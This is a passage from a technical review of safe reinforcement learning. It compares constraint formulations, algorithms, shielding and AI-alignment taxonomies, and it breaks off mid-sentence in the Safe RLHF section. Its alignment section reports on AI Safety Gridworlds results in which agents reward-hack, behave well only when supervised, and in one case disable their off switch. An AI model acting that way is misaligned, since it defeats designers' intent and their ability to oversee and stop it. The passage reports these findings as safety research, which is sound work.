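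**Almost-sure totals.** Lemma 3 sets dₜ = ηₜ, without the average. This limit also varies, but it depends on what has happened in the current run, and the rule for calculating it is the same for every policy. At the second corner, the limit is 0 if the robot has cut the first corner and 1 if it has not. The survey defines a varying limit as a fixed number for each step, so this limit still does not fit the definition.

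*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) introduced this form and defined it more carefully. It assumed that the agent learns each limit only on reaching that step, so a limit can depend on the run so far. The survey's definition omits this assumption.

Adding η to the state, as Sootla and colleagues do, removes the dependence on history. The remaining budget must then never fall below zero, and this limit is the same for all steps and policies. The robot can also act on η, for instance by cutting the second corner only if it went round the first. Strictly speaking, this is a new decision problem with more states, while the survey's definition compares constraints on the same problem. Adding η also weakens the case for the varying limit, because a fixed limit is then enough to express a total.

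The same remedy is less useful for expected totals. E_π[ηₜ] is an average over all the runs that a policy could produce, so the robot cannot calculate it from its own run. Designers could add the running total to the state and require its expected value to stay within d at every step. Since costs are never negative, this requirement is equivalent to the original constraint, so it has none of the practical advantage of checking one step at a time.

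The 2023 paper has a similar problem. It puts expected total costs out of scope, but it transforms expected visits, a special case of those costs, into an almost-sure per-step constraint whose limit again depends on the policy. The survey moves expected visits to the expectation forms, where they fit better.

### How loose the union bound is

Theorem 2 rests on the union bound, also called Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For unsafe states, this gives

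Pr[ sₜ ∈ U at some step t ] ≤ Σₜ Pr[ sₜ ∈ U ] = E[ number of steps in U ]

A designer who wants at most 1% of runs to include a violation can therefore require the expected number of unsafe steps to be at most 0.01. Fixed per-step limits that add up to 0.01 also work, so this theorem does not depend on the faulty step in Lemma 2.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. If each of 100 steps carries a 1% risk, the sum is 1, so the bound only limits the probability of a violation to 100%. As in the wet-floor example, the true probability could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how the violations cluster. A designer using the approximation would reject Policy A even though it meets a joint limit of 1%, because its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, fifty times what the approximation allows. To meet the approximation's limit, Policy A would have to fail in only 0.02% of runs.

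*Event Constrained Programming* (2025) describes the same approach in optimization more generally. Designers usually divide the allowed risk equally among the individual constraints because optimizing the division tends to make the problem intractable. Even the best division often gives a quite conservative result. The survey's definition of a conservative approximation does not measure how restrictive the approximation is. It requires only that the approximation allow nothing the original constraint forbids, so a constraint that no policy can satisfy would qualify.

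Wachi and colleagues credit the approximation to Ono, Pavone and colleagues, in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, who turned to it because a joint chance constraint is not a sum of costs for individual steps. With a little memory, however, it can become one. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) adds a yes-or-no variable to the state that records whether the run has been safe so far. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, add a second variable ψ, which is 1 only at the first violation of a run. Its sum over a run is then 1 if the run has any violation and 0 if it has none, so

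E[ Σₜ ψₜ ] = Pr[ at least one violation ]

For policy A, the left side is 0.01, which equals the joint risk. The joint chance constraint has been converted exactly into a constraint on expected total cost. Geibel and Wysotzki did the same in 2005 by ending the run at the first error state. The method of Cordiano and colleagues, however, needs a model of the system for its offline calculations.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses neither the bound nor the extra variables. It classifies each whole run as safe or unsafe and estimates from sampled runs how a change in the policy would affect the share that are safe. Policies trained with this method worked on a real humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, although the experiments did not meet all the assumptions behind the method's guarantees. In 2024 Wachi and colleagues called joint chance constraints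 quite challenging to solve directly, but that difficulty now looks like less of an obstacle.

Even an exact solution to the constrained problem can produce bad behaviour. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with a probability of at least 60% while using little energy. Under the standard formulation, the robot sometimes abandoned the delivery, because a failed run could use little energy and the constraint allowed up to 40% of runs to fail. They changed the objective to count only the energy used in safe, successful runs, and the average for those runs fell from 21.8 to 19.7. The survey's seven constraint forms do not distinguish between these two formulations, because the survey keeps the objective fixed.

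### Where the algorithms, guarantees and software are

The survey lists 47 representative algorithms by the form of their constraint, with their theoretical guarantees and public software. The counts below come from that list. A shared library is a maintained collection of algorithms by different researchers, such as OmniSafe or SafePO.

| Form | Algorithms | Guaranteed safe during training | In a shared library |
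|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 23 | 6 | 14 |
| Expected visits | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint chance constraint | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Expected cost per step | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Almost-sure total cost | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Almost-sure per step, fixed | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Almost-sure per step, varying | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Almost half of the algorithms use the expected total cost. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to its similarity to the expected return, since a weighted sum of reward and cost is just another reward if both use the same discount factor. Lagrangian methods can therefore use ordinary learning algorithms. Most of the guarantees of safety during training belong to algorithms with other forms of constraint. Five of the six in the first row belong to offline algorithms, which are safe during training only because they learn from recorded data and never act.

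The shared libraries give engineers little choice. They contain 13 of the listed algorithms that learn by acting. None of the 13 has a guarantee during training, and four have one after convergence. The libraries have no algorithms for the two forms of constraint that the survey recommends for the long run, although some researchers have published their own code.

The guarantee column needs some caution. It lists Safety Layer as safe both during and after training, whereas Zhao and colleagues list no guarantee for the same method. An algorithm can also achieve less than the form of its problem requires. For example, Berkenkamp and colleagues' method appears under an almost-sure form, but their proof holds only with high probability.

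*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* pairs a varying cost limit with an algorithm called MASE. At each step, the agent estimates the cost of every available action, with a margin of error. It takes an action only if the estimate plus the margin is within the current limit. If no action qualifies, the agent makes an emergency stop, which returns it to the start, and receives a penalty that grows as its estimates become more certain. In tests on grid worlds and Safety Gym, MASE violated no constraints, even during training.

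The emergency stop is there because an agent can run out of permitted actions, which complicates the claim that per-step limits are easier to handle. If the limit is 0.1 and every available action would use 0.5, the agent has no permitted move. A robot that has nearly exhausted its budget can end up in the same position, so it has to plan ahead even though the limit is checked one step at a time. MASE assumes that someone can always reset the agent, which its designers acknowledge may be too expensive in remote or hazardous places.

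### Forms outside the seven

Wachi and colleagues name several kinds of constraint that their theory leaves out, including a limit on the variance of the return, which is useful in finance, and a requirement that the agent can always get back to its initial safe state. As printed, their formula for the first limits the variance of the expected return, which is a single number for each policy, so the variance is zero and every policy would satisfy the limit.

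They also leave out constraints written in a language instead of numbers. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for describing the order of events, such as "never enter the lift before its doors are fully open". A cost on the robot's position alone cannot express this rule, because the same move is allowed or forbidden depending on what happened earlier. The state therefore has to record whether the doors have opened, just as it has to record the remaining budget. Some researchers have also used ordinary language, which lets people without technical training state a constraint. Wachi and colleagues find this promising because language models have improved, and they mention Safe RLHF, which trains such models to be both helpful and harmless, as an application.

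Some numerical forms are missing too. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires the total discounted cost to stay within a limit with at least a chosen probability. This constraint lies between the expected total and the almost-sure total. Policy A would pass if 1% of runs were allowed to exceed the limit, but fail if only 0.5% were. The policy may depend on the run so far, because the best action can depend on the cost already incurred.

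Another missing form limits the *conditional value at risk*, the average cost of a chosen percentage of the worst runs. Over the worst 1% of runs, policy A averages 50 and policy B averages 1. Over the worst 10%, they average 5 and 1. By lowering the percentage, a designer can move gradually from a limit on the average of all runs to nearly a limit on every run. In experiments by Sootla and colleagues, however, policies trained under such a limit still exceeded the budget in a significant number of runs.

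In all seven forms, the cost function (or the set of unsafe states) and the limit are given. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) addresses a problem in which the designers can state neither the cost nor the limit, and the agent has to infer both from people's preferences. In the survey's scheme, this problem would have the same form as an ordinary CMDP.

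## Sorting by algorithm or by enforcement mechanism

After choosing a form of constraint, an engineer still has to pick an algorithm, and Wachi and colleagues list 23 for constraints on expected total cost alone. Other surveys help with that choice by grouping methods according to how they train the policy or what they do when the agent proposes an unsafe action.

### Eleven methods for two kinds of constraint

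Liu and colleagues first divide constraints into cumulative ones, which limit a sum or mean of costs, and instantaneous ones, which apply at every step. Instantaneous constraints can be explicit or implicit. An agent can check an explicit constraint, such as a cap on storage, with a formula before it acts. An implicit constraint, such as a limit on network delay, depends on how a complicated system responds, so the agent has to learn it from data.

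The difference matters to a builder because some explicit constraints are easy to guarantee. Suppose an agent divides a network's bandwidth among three services, and the shares must add up to 1. A softmax layer at the end of the policy network turns any outputs aₖ into valid shares:

a′ₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

A softmax layer turns outputs of 2, 1 and 0 into shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which add up to 1 even before training. Nobody can build a similar layer to limit network delay without knowing how delay depends on the shares. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same categories but says that instantaneous constraints in general require a learned checking function, which is true only of implicit constraints, such as the limit on delay.

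Within each kind of constraint, Liu and colleagues sort methods by algorithm and rate each method on four dimensions, using three marks that range from × (worst) to ✓ (best).

| Constraint | Method | How it works | Performance | Scalability | Computation | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Lagrangian | Penalizes costs by an adjustable amount | ✓ | ✓ | × | × |
| | Constrained policy optimization | Keeps each update small and close to the limits | – | ✓ | × | ✓ |
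| | Interior-point | Adds a penalty that grows without bound near a limit | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| | Projection-based | Improves the reward, then moves to the closest policy within the limits | ✓ | ✓ | × | ✓ |
| | Lyapunov | Replaces the limit on a total with linear limits on each step | ✓ | ✓ | × | × |
| | Backward Markov chain | Estimates the cost so far and limits each step accordingly | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
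| | State augmentation | Extends the state so that a probability becomes an expected total | – | × | ✓ | – |
| Instantaneous | Lagrangian | Penalizes violations at each step | ✓ | ✓ | × | × |
| | Safety layer | Moves each action to the nearest allowed one | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | × |
| | Gaussian process | Predicts the costs of neighbouring states and explores where they look safe | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| | Human in the loop | A person blocks dangerous actions | ✓ | × | ✓ | × |

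The marks are a rough guide at best. Lyapunov methods get the worst mark for theory, although the text describes them as an effective way to guarantee cumulative constraints. The Gaussian process gets full marks, but it needs a safe starting point and assumes that similar states have similar costs.

None of the four dimensions records whether the agent violates its constraints during training. Liu and colleagues write that methods for cumulative constraints often exceed their limits in training but produce a final policy that respects them. Agents can usually avoid violating explicit instantaneous constraints. Liu and colleagues consider a human in the loop the only current way to prevent every violation of implicit ones. In the method they cite, a person watches the agent constantly and blocks dangerous actions, and a second learner then imitates the person's decisions. This takes too much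 of the person's time to work in complex environments. The method also gets the same mark for theory as the Lagrangian methods, which routinely exceed their limits while they learn.

Their proposed metrics are more informative here. For instantaneous constraints, they recommend reporting the total number of violations and the number per interaction step. If researchers count from the first step of training, these figures include early violations even when the final policy is safe.

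### How a Lagrangian method sets its penalty

Liu and colleagues call Lagrangian relaxation the most common approach to cumulative constraints. As in the corridor, it alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the penalty λ. Kushwaha and colleagues write the penalized reward as

r_λ(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ c(s, a)

The update to the penalty is

λ ← max{ 0, λ + α( J꜀(π) − d ) }

The step size α determines how quickly the penalty changes, and the maximum keeps the penalty from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for incurring costs.

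Suppose the delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 for each move onto a tile beside the stairs, and its total cost per run is limited to 5. A direct route takes 10 moves, 8 of them beside the stairs, and a detour takes 14 moves, 3 of them beside the stairs. With the delivery bonus of 20 and no falls or discounting, the direct route returns 10 and the detour returns 6. Let λ be 0.7 and α be 0.1.

With this penalty, the direct route is worth 10 − 0.7 × 8 = 4.4 and the detour 6 − 0.7 × 3 = 3.9. The robot takes the direct route and exceeds its limit by 3, so the first update is

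λ = 0.7 + 0.1 × (8 − 5) = 1.0

Now the direct route is worth 2 and the detour 3. The robot switches to the detour, which is 2 below the limit, and the second update is

λ = 1.0 + 0.1 × (3 − 5) = 0.8

At a penalty of 0.8, both routes are worth 3.6. The best policy within the limit takes the direct route in 40% of runs, for an expected cost of 5 and an expected return of 7.6. The update finds the right penalty but not the 40% split, so the robot keeps switching between the routes, as it did in the corridor. A single constraint is enough to require a randomized policy here, although Kushwaha and colleagues associate that need with multiple constraints.

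With α at 1 instead of 0.1, λ would jump from 0.7 to 3.7, then drop to 1.7 and then to 0. Liu and colleagues report this sensitivity to the step size and also to the starting value of λ. The interior-point method avoids learning a multiplier by adding the logarithm of the remaining slack to the objective. This term falls towards minus infinity as the policy approaches the constraint limit. The method needs a starting policy that already satisfies the constraints, whereas a Lagrangian method can start from any policy.

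If the problem is small and the designers know the transition probabilities, they can skip this search and solve a linear program. Its variables are

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

which measure how often, with discounting, the robot takes each action in each state. The reward and the cost are both weighted sums of these variables, so standard software can find the optimum. The program also needs a set of flow equations, which ensure that the robot enters each state as often as it leaves it, with adjustments for starting states and discounting.

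The program in Kushwaha and colleagues' survey has a scaling error. They require Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d, but the factor 1 − γ makes that sum equal to (1 − γ) J꜀, so the right-hand side should be (1 − γ) d. With γ at 0.99, the printed constraint is 100 times too loose. An intended limit of 0.01 on expected falls becomes a limit of 1, which would let the robot fall in every run.

### The five 2H3W questions

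Gu and colleagues organize their review around five questions. They call these "2H3W" because two begin with "how" and three with "what".

| Question | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| How can an agent search for a safe policy? | With Lagrangian methods, trust regions with safety constraints, formal methods, Lyapunov functions or Gaussian processes |
| How much training data does it need? | This depends on the algorithm; few studies address the question, especially for industrial use |
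| What progress have applications made? | Researchers have worked on driving, robotics, video compression and vehicle scheduling, but real-world use is still a long way off |
| What benchmarks allow a fair test? | AI Safety Gridworlds, Safety Gym and several multi-agent suites, with costs and rewards tailored to their tasks |
| What challenges remain? | Protecting people and surroundings, dilemmas in which every option harms someone, application standards, and safety among several agents |

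The question about data is especially important in safe reinforcement learning, because an algorithm may exceed its limit on every run until it converges. Checking a finished policy takes many runs, and finding one can take far more. By the same calculation as for the simulated racing cars, an engineer needs 299 runs without a fall to be 95% confident that falls occur in at most 1% of runs.

Gu and colleagues warn that the choice of costs and limits affects benchmark results. A loose cost function may fail to keep the agent safe during learning, and a limit of zero or below can lead to poor rewards. Two algorithms tested on the same robots with different limits are therefore hard to compare.

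Gu and colleagues use the five questions more to organize the review's chapters than to sort methods. They sort methods mainly by whether the agent uses a model of its surroundings and whether it acts alone. An engineer can't tell from either criterion how safe the resulting agent will be. For example, Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which the review classes as model-based, has a parameter δ that the designer can set anywhere from 0, which takes full account of risk, to 1, which ignores safety.

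The families in their first answer also overlap, because they are based on different parts of a method. For example, Berkenkamp and colleagues' method for expanding a region of attraction uses both a Gaussian process and a Lyapunov function.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues cover only methods with hard guarantees and sort them by how they intervene between the policy and the robot. All need a way to verify whether an action is safe. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for one known to be safe, such as the output of a backup controller or a random choice from the safe actions. *Projection* swaps the unsafe action for the closest safe one. *Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses.

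Suppose the delivery robot can move sideways at five speeds, with positive speeds taking it towards the stairs. The verifier finds that 1 metre per second is unsafe from the robot's current position, but the policy would choose that speed 60% of the time. The table shows how often the robot moves at each speed if the replacement action is to stop.

| Speed in metres per second | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
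|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Replacement | 5% | 5% | 70% | 20% | 0% |
| Projection | 5% | 5% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| Masking | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 0% |

Projection, replacement and masking all prevent the unsafe speed, but the robot behaves differently under each. With projection, it moves at the fastest safe speed 80% of the time, which keeps it close to both the policy's original choice and the verifier's limit. With replacement, it mostly stands still. Masking divides the unsafe speed's 60% probability among the safe speeds in proportion to their original probabilities.

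Replacement, masking and projection also differ in what the designers must provide. Replacement requires one action known to be safe and a way to check the proposed action. Masking requires the whole set of safe actions, which is easy to compute for five speeds but hard for a robot arm with continuous controls. Projection suits continuous controls better, but requires solving an optimization problem at each intervention.

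Correcting actions can also make learning harder, as with Zhao and colleagues' safety monitors. Liu and colleagues note that projection can bias the updates of policies that draw continuous actions from a Gaussian distribution, a standard choice in deep reinforcement learning.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the approaches on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor. Replacement performed best, even though it is comparatively simple to build. Training also improved when they subtracted a penalty from the reward each time the safety check intervened, which discourages the policy from proposing unsafe actions.

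The result for replacement may not carry over to other tasks. In both tasks here, the goal is to stay balanced, so an action that keeps the system safe also tends to help with the task. By contrast, a delivery robot that stops beside the stairs is safe but no closer to its destination. The benefit of the penalty seems more likely to generalize, because the penalty addresses a problem that any correcting mechanism can have.

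### What a shield permits

Shielding developed from formal methods, in which engineers prove that a system meets a logical specification. Designers write the safety requirement in temporal logic, and software uses it to build a shield that blocks any action that could violate the requirement. Kushwaha and Biron describe one study in which shielded agents also learned better than unshielded ones, and another that compared a single shield for a whole group of agents with separate shields for subgroups. They say the main drawback is that shielding requires prior information about the system.

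*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that uses recorded data instead of exact knowledge of the system. The data give an estimated range for each safety-relevant transition probability. The shield uses the worst value in each range and limits how often the agent may take a risky action, so that the total probability of breaking the requirement stays below a threshold.

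In the original corridor example, the short route leads to a fall in 2% of runs, and the limit is 1%. Suppose the designers don't know the 2% rate but have records of 50 earlier runs on the short route, none with a fall. The chance of such a record is 36%. A shield that assumed the true rate was zero would always allow the short route and so exceed the limit. But from 50 runs without a fall, the designers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at most 5.8%. A robust shield would therefore let the robot take the short route in at most 17% of runs, since 0.17 × 5.8% is just under 1%.

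With records of 2,000 runs and 40 falls, the upper bound drops to about 2.6%, and the permitted share rises to 38%. As the data accumulate, the share approaches 50%, which is optimal for this limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits exactly the policies that are safe under all the probabilities in its ranges. In their experiments, the agents stayed safe and earned higher returns with more data, while a shield based on single estimates could violate the safety requirement.

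The corridor shield doesn't fit neatly into Krasowski and colleagues' scheme. Like masking, it acts before the robot chooses, but it caps the probability of taking the short route at 17% instead of removing that option. A robot that takes the short route as often as the cap allows still falls in about 0.34% of runs.

### Narrower and wider reviews since 2025

Kushwaha and colleagues mainly cover the CMDP, which they call the prevalent formalism, and largely leave the other objectives in García and Fernández's first branch to earlier surveys. They also address safety among several agents, which they say no comprehensive survey had yet covered, and three of their five open research problems concern it. Even a simple limit becomes more complicated with several agents. If two robots each keep to one expected fall per hundred runs, together they may have two, so a building-wide limit of one has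 to be divided between them, or they have to coordinate.

Kushwaha and colleagues' treatment of per-step limits shows a drawback of fitting everything into one formalism. They write that a CMDP can encode such a limit by sending the agent to a permanent failure state, with a heavy penalty, after any violation. This works only if the penalty is large enough for the risks involved. Suppose better tyres reduce the risk of a fall on the corridor's short route to 0.1%, and a fall carries a penalty of 1,000. The short route then averages about 13.98, against 11 for the wide one, so the robot takes the short route even though it sometimes falls. Kushwaha and colleagues acknowledge that designers often use external mechanisms such as safety filters instead.

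Kushwaha and Biron cover only methods that build a Lyapunov or barrier function into the learning process, and exclude constrained methods without one. They sort these methods first by type of certificate (Lyapunov, barrier, or both) and then by what the certificate does in the algorithm. It can shape the reward, serve as the agent's value function, add a term to the training loss, correct the policy, filter individual actions, support formal verification, or act as a constraint in the optimization. The second criterion separates, for example, a barrier function in the reward, which only discourages unsafe actions, from one in a filter, which can block them.

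A typical problem with the combined methods is that their Lyapunov and barrier conditions can conflict. For example, the Lyapunov condition may require a robot to approach its target at 0.5 metres per second or more, while the barrier condition allows at most 0.2 because a pillar is in the way. A common solution is to relax the Lyapunov condition by a slack variable, here 0.3, so that the robot approaches slowly and stays safe. Barrier filters can also cause deadlock. If the learner keeps steering straight towards a target behind the pillar, the filter may hold the robot still indefinitely.

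Kushwaha and Biron find that research has moved from model-based to model-free methods since 2017, and that combined certificates have been the most active area since 2022. Their comparison with earlier surveys covers eight topics, including CMDPs, benchmarks, applications and the literature of 2023 to 2025. It uses a four-level scale whose lowest mark can mean that a survey omitted the topic, that the topic was outside its scope, or that the research did not exist yet. The comparison is useful for finding a survey on a given topic, but not for judging a survey's quality.

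### The same tool for different safety problems

The argument for these schemes is that they reflect choices a builder has to make. Someone with a trained policy and an accurate model can add a projection step without retraining, while someone with neither may have to start with a Lagrangian method. Classifying methods by constraint alone would not show this difference. A Lagrangian method and a shield can both aim to limit falls to 1% of runs, but as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, only the shield can guarantee that limit throughout learning. It can do so because it starts with data about the risks.

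Methods with the same name may solve different safety problems. In their table, Liu and colleagues list Lagrangian methods under both kinds of constraint, with identical marks. The Lyapunov methods in the table keep an expected total cost within its limit, whereas Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Lyapunov function to keep a pendulum from falling over. An engineer who chooses "a Lyapunov method" to prevent falls could end up with one that only limits the average number of falls.

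"Projection" is also ambiguous. In Krasowski and colleagues' scheme, it corrects a single action, so the robot never carries out an action the verifier has found unsafe. The projection-based method in Liu and colleagues' table corrects the whole policy until its average cost is within the limit, and the corrected policy may still choose an unsafe action at any step. The practical schemes therefore work best for an engineer who already knows which safety problem needs solving. Krasowski and colleagues take this into account by recommending methods according to the safety specification as well as the learning algorithm and the type of action space.

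## Alignment framings: was the right goal specified

Even a reliably enforced constraint does not prevent harm from a hazard the designers forgot, like the glass door in the corridor. Research on AI alignment, which aims to make systems do what people intend, starts from such mistakes. The field has its own classification schemes, and constrained reinforcement learning has only a small place in them.

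### Accidents sorted by where they begin

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. They sort accidents by where in the design process things went wrong, and use an office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems.

| What went wrong | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
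| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is faster |
| | Reward hacking | It covers a mess instead of cleaning it up |
| The objective is right but too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | It throws out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| The objective is right but the data or the model is poor | Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
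| | Distributional shift | It cleans a factory floor the way it learned to clean an office |

Nearly all the work in the earlier sections belongs in the row for safe exploration, which Amodei and colleagues call arguably the most studied of the five problems. They refer readers to García and Fernández for a full review and list six approaches: risk-sensitive objectives, demonstrations, simulation, staying within a region known to be safe, limiting exploration to actions a trusted policy could recover from, and checking actions with a person. The first approach, changing the objective, is one of the two main branches in García and Fernández's classification.

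Constraints also come up in the discussion of negative side effects. Designers can penalize the robot for knocking over a vase, but nobody can list everything else in an office that it could damage. Amodei and colleagues suggest that designers want something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". One of their proposals is to give the agent a budget that limits its total impact. The hard part is defining impact. If it means any difference from the office's initial state, the robot also has a reason to stop people from moving the chairs.

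### The score the agent cannot see

Leike and colleagues turned eight safety problems into small grid worlds. In each grid, the agent receives a reward R but never observes the performance function R*, which measures what the designers want. If R and R* are identical, the grid poses a *robustness* problem, in which something makes the reward hard to earn. If they differ, it poses a *specification* problem.

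In the grid with an absent supervisor, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every move. A short path to the goal crosses a yellow tile, and a longer path avoids it. At the start of each run, a coin toss decides whether a supervisor is present, and the agent can see the result. Stepping on the yellow tile loses the agent 30 points if the supervisor is there and nothing otherwise. The designers want the agent to avoid the tile in either case, so R* always deducts the 30 points.

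Suppose the short path takes 6 moves and the long one takes 10. The averages over many runs are then:

| Policy | Reward R | Performance R* |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the long path | 40 | 40 |
| Take the short path only when unsupervised | 42 | 27 |
| Always take the short path | 29 | 14 |

An agent that maximizes its reward therefore learns to behave well only under supervision.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid. On two of the grids, both learned to collect reward without doing the intended task. In a boat race, they moved back and forth over one rewarded tile instead of completing laps. In a tomato-watering task, they stood in a bucket that made every plant look watered. A2C also learned to press a button that disabled its off switch, while Rainbow did not. Leike and colleagues concede that judging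 agents by a score hidden from them can seem unfair, but they argue that designers of real systems often leave out part of what they want.

Adding a constraint would not necessarily help. Suppose the designers set a cost of 1 for the yellow tile and a limit of zero, but only the supervisor can record the cost. The agent that cheats when unsupervised then has a recorded cost of zero on every run, so it satisfies all seven of Wachi and colleagues' forms of constraint. If the cost signal also worked when the supervisor was absent, even the simplest form would rule out the cheating.

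Leike and colleagues test constrained learning in a separate grid, which they classify under robustness. A robot has to cross an island without entering the water, which would break it. At every step it receives its distance from the nearest water, and this number must stay above zero even during learning. Zhao and colleagues would classify this as a state-wise constraint with safety during training. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times, as neither had a mechanism for using the constraint signal.

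Leike and colleagues suggest prioritizing specification problems because robustness problems tend to correct themselves. An agent that becomes more robust earns more reward, whereas a faulty reward function gives the agent no incentive to fix it. The argument is persuasive for the final policy but much less so for harm during training, since the island robot learns to avoid the water by entering it and breaking.

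Whether a problem counts as one of specification or robustness also depends on how someone writes R*. On one of the grids, the agent can drink whisky for 5 extra points, after which 90% of its moves are random. Leike and colleagues count the 5 points in both functions, which makes this a robustness problem. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a version of this grid but subtracts the 5 points from R*. Under the original rule, that makes it a specification problem, although the desired behaviour is the same.

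Researchers have since tried the grids on language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), one model averaged 45.98 points on the island grid, so it must have reached the goal in nearly every run. It failed on a grid where the position of a bridge over lava changes between training and testing, averaging −34.12, though it did better than Rainbow (−72.5) and A2C (−78.5).

### Assurance, monitoring and the place of constraints

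In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind added a third category, *assurance*, to specification and robustness. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) explains their scheme with a robot vacuum cleaner. A robot rewarded for collecting dirt has a specification problem if it punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt repeatedly. It has a robustness problem if it breaks a vase because its training data contained nothing similar. Assurance is about whether people can understand the robot's policy and switch the robot off safely. Ortega had co-written the grid worlds paper, which classified the off switch under specification.

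CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories in a series of introductory briefs. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning* distinguishes the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer writes down, and what the system does. Most work on constrained learning is meant to make the system's behaviour match the written objective.

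*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into four problems. *Robustness* means withstanding attackers and extreme events, and *monitoring* means detecting misuse, anomalies and hidden abilities. *Alignment* means building systems that represent human values and pursue them safely. *Systemic safety* covers risks from the wider setting, such as cyberattacks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this scope is wider than that of Amodei and colleagues. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues discuss constraints in one sentence, where they recommend teaching systems to abide by them as one way to avoid unintended consequences.

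| Scheme | Categories | Where constrained learning fits |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Wrong objective; objective too expensive to check; poor data or model | Safe exploration, under poor data or model |
| Leike and colleagues | Specification; robustness | Safe exploration, under robustness |
| Ortega, Maini and colleagues | Specification; robustness; assurance | Mostly robustness, though a safety filter could also count as assurance |
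| Hendrycks and colleagues | Robustness; monitoring; alignment; systemic safety | Unintended consequences, under alignment |

Constrained learning moved from the robustness category to the alignment category between 2017 and 2021, although no change in the methods explains the move. Both placements are reasonable, because a constrained problem has two parts. Writing down a cost and a limit is specification, and finding a policy that stays within the limit is closer to robustness. None of the four schemes separates these parts, so a method for learning the cost and a method for enforcing the limit can fall in the same category.

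### A standard formalism for safe exploration

Amodei also helped connect the two literatures. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. They argued that designers should state safety requirements separately from the task and that constraints are a natural way to do so, but they did not recommend a particular algorithm.

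They point out that safety usually has a saturation point. A robot that keeps well clear of people does not become meaningfully safer by staying twice as far away. A constraint can set its limit at this point, whereas a penalty for being close keeps pushing the robot further away. They also reject safety measures based only on the return, such as its variance or a minimum value, because these mix up doing the task well with doing it safely. This objection rules out most of García and Fernández's examples of the constrained criterion, which limit the return itself.

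The proposal came with the Safety Gym benchmark, which OpenAI announced in *Safety Gym* in November 2019. Each task has a reward and a separate cost for unsafe events. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's return and cost, along with the average cost per step over all of training.

They tested several algorithms on 18 tasks and compared them with unconstrained proximal policy optimization, which scores 100% in every column of the table.

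| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimization with a Lagrange multiplier | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The Lagrangian version came close to the limit but lost about three quarters of the return. Constrained policy optimization, which has a stronger theoretical basis, was surprisingly bad at staying within the limit. Even the Lagrangian agent incurred costs during training at about a quarter of the unconstrained rate, so using the formalism did not by itself make exploration safe.

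Safety Gym also contains a small version of the problem that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. In its easier navigation tasks, a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazardous areas. The scene also contains a vase, but hitting it has no cost, so an agent could break it in every run and still have a perfect safety record. The harder tasks do include a cost for hitting vases, but this helps only because someone thought to specify it.

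### Learning the cost from people

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses people's judgments to define the cost of a language model's responses. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses. A *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to get high scores from it. A single score covers both helpfulness and harm, so a detailed answer to a dangerous question may gain points for being helpful and lose them for being harmful.

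Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* C on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. C is meant to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero.

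If x is a prompt and y is the language model's response, the problem they wanted to solve is

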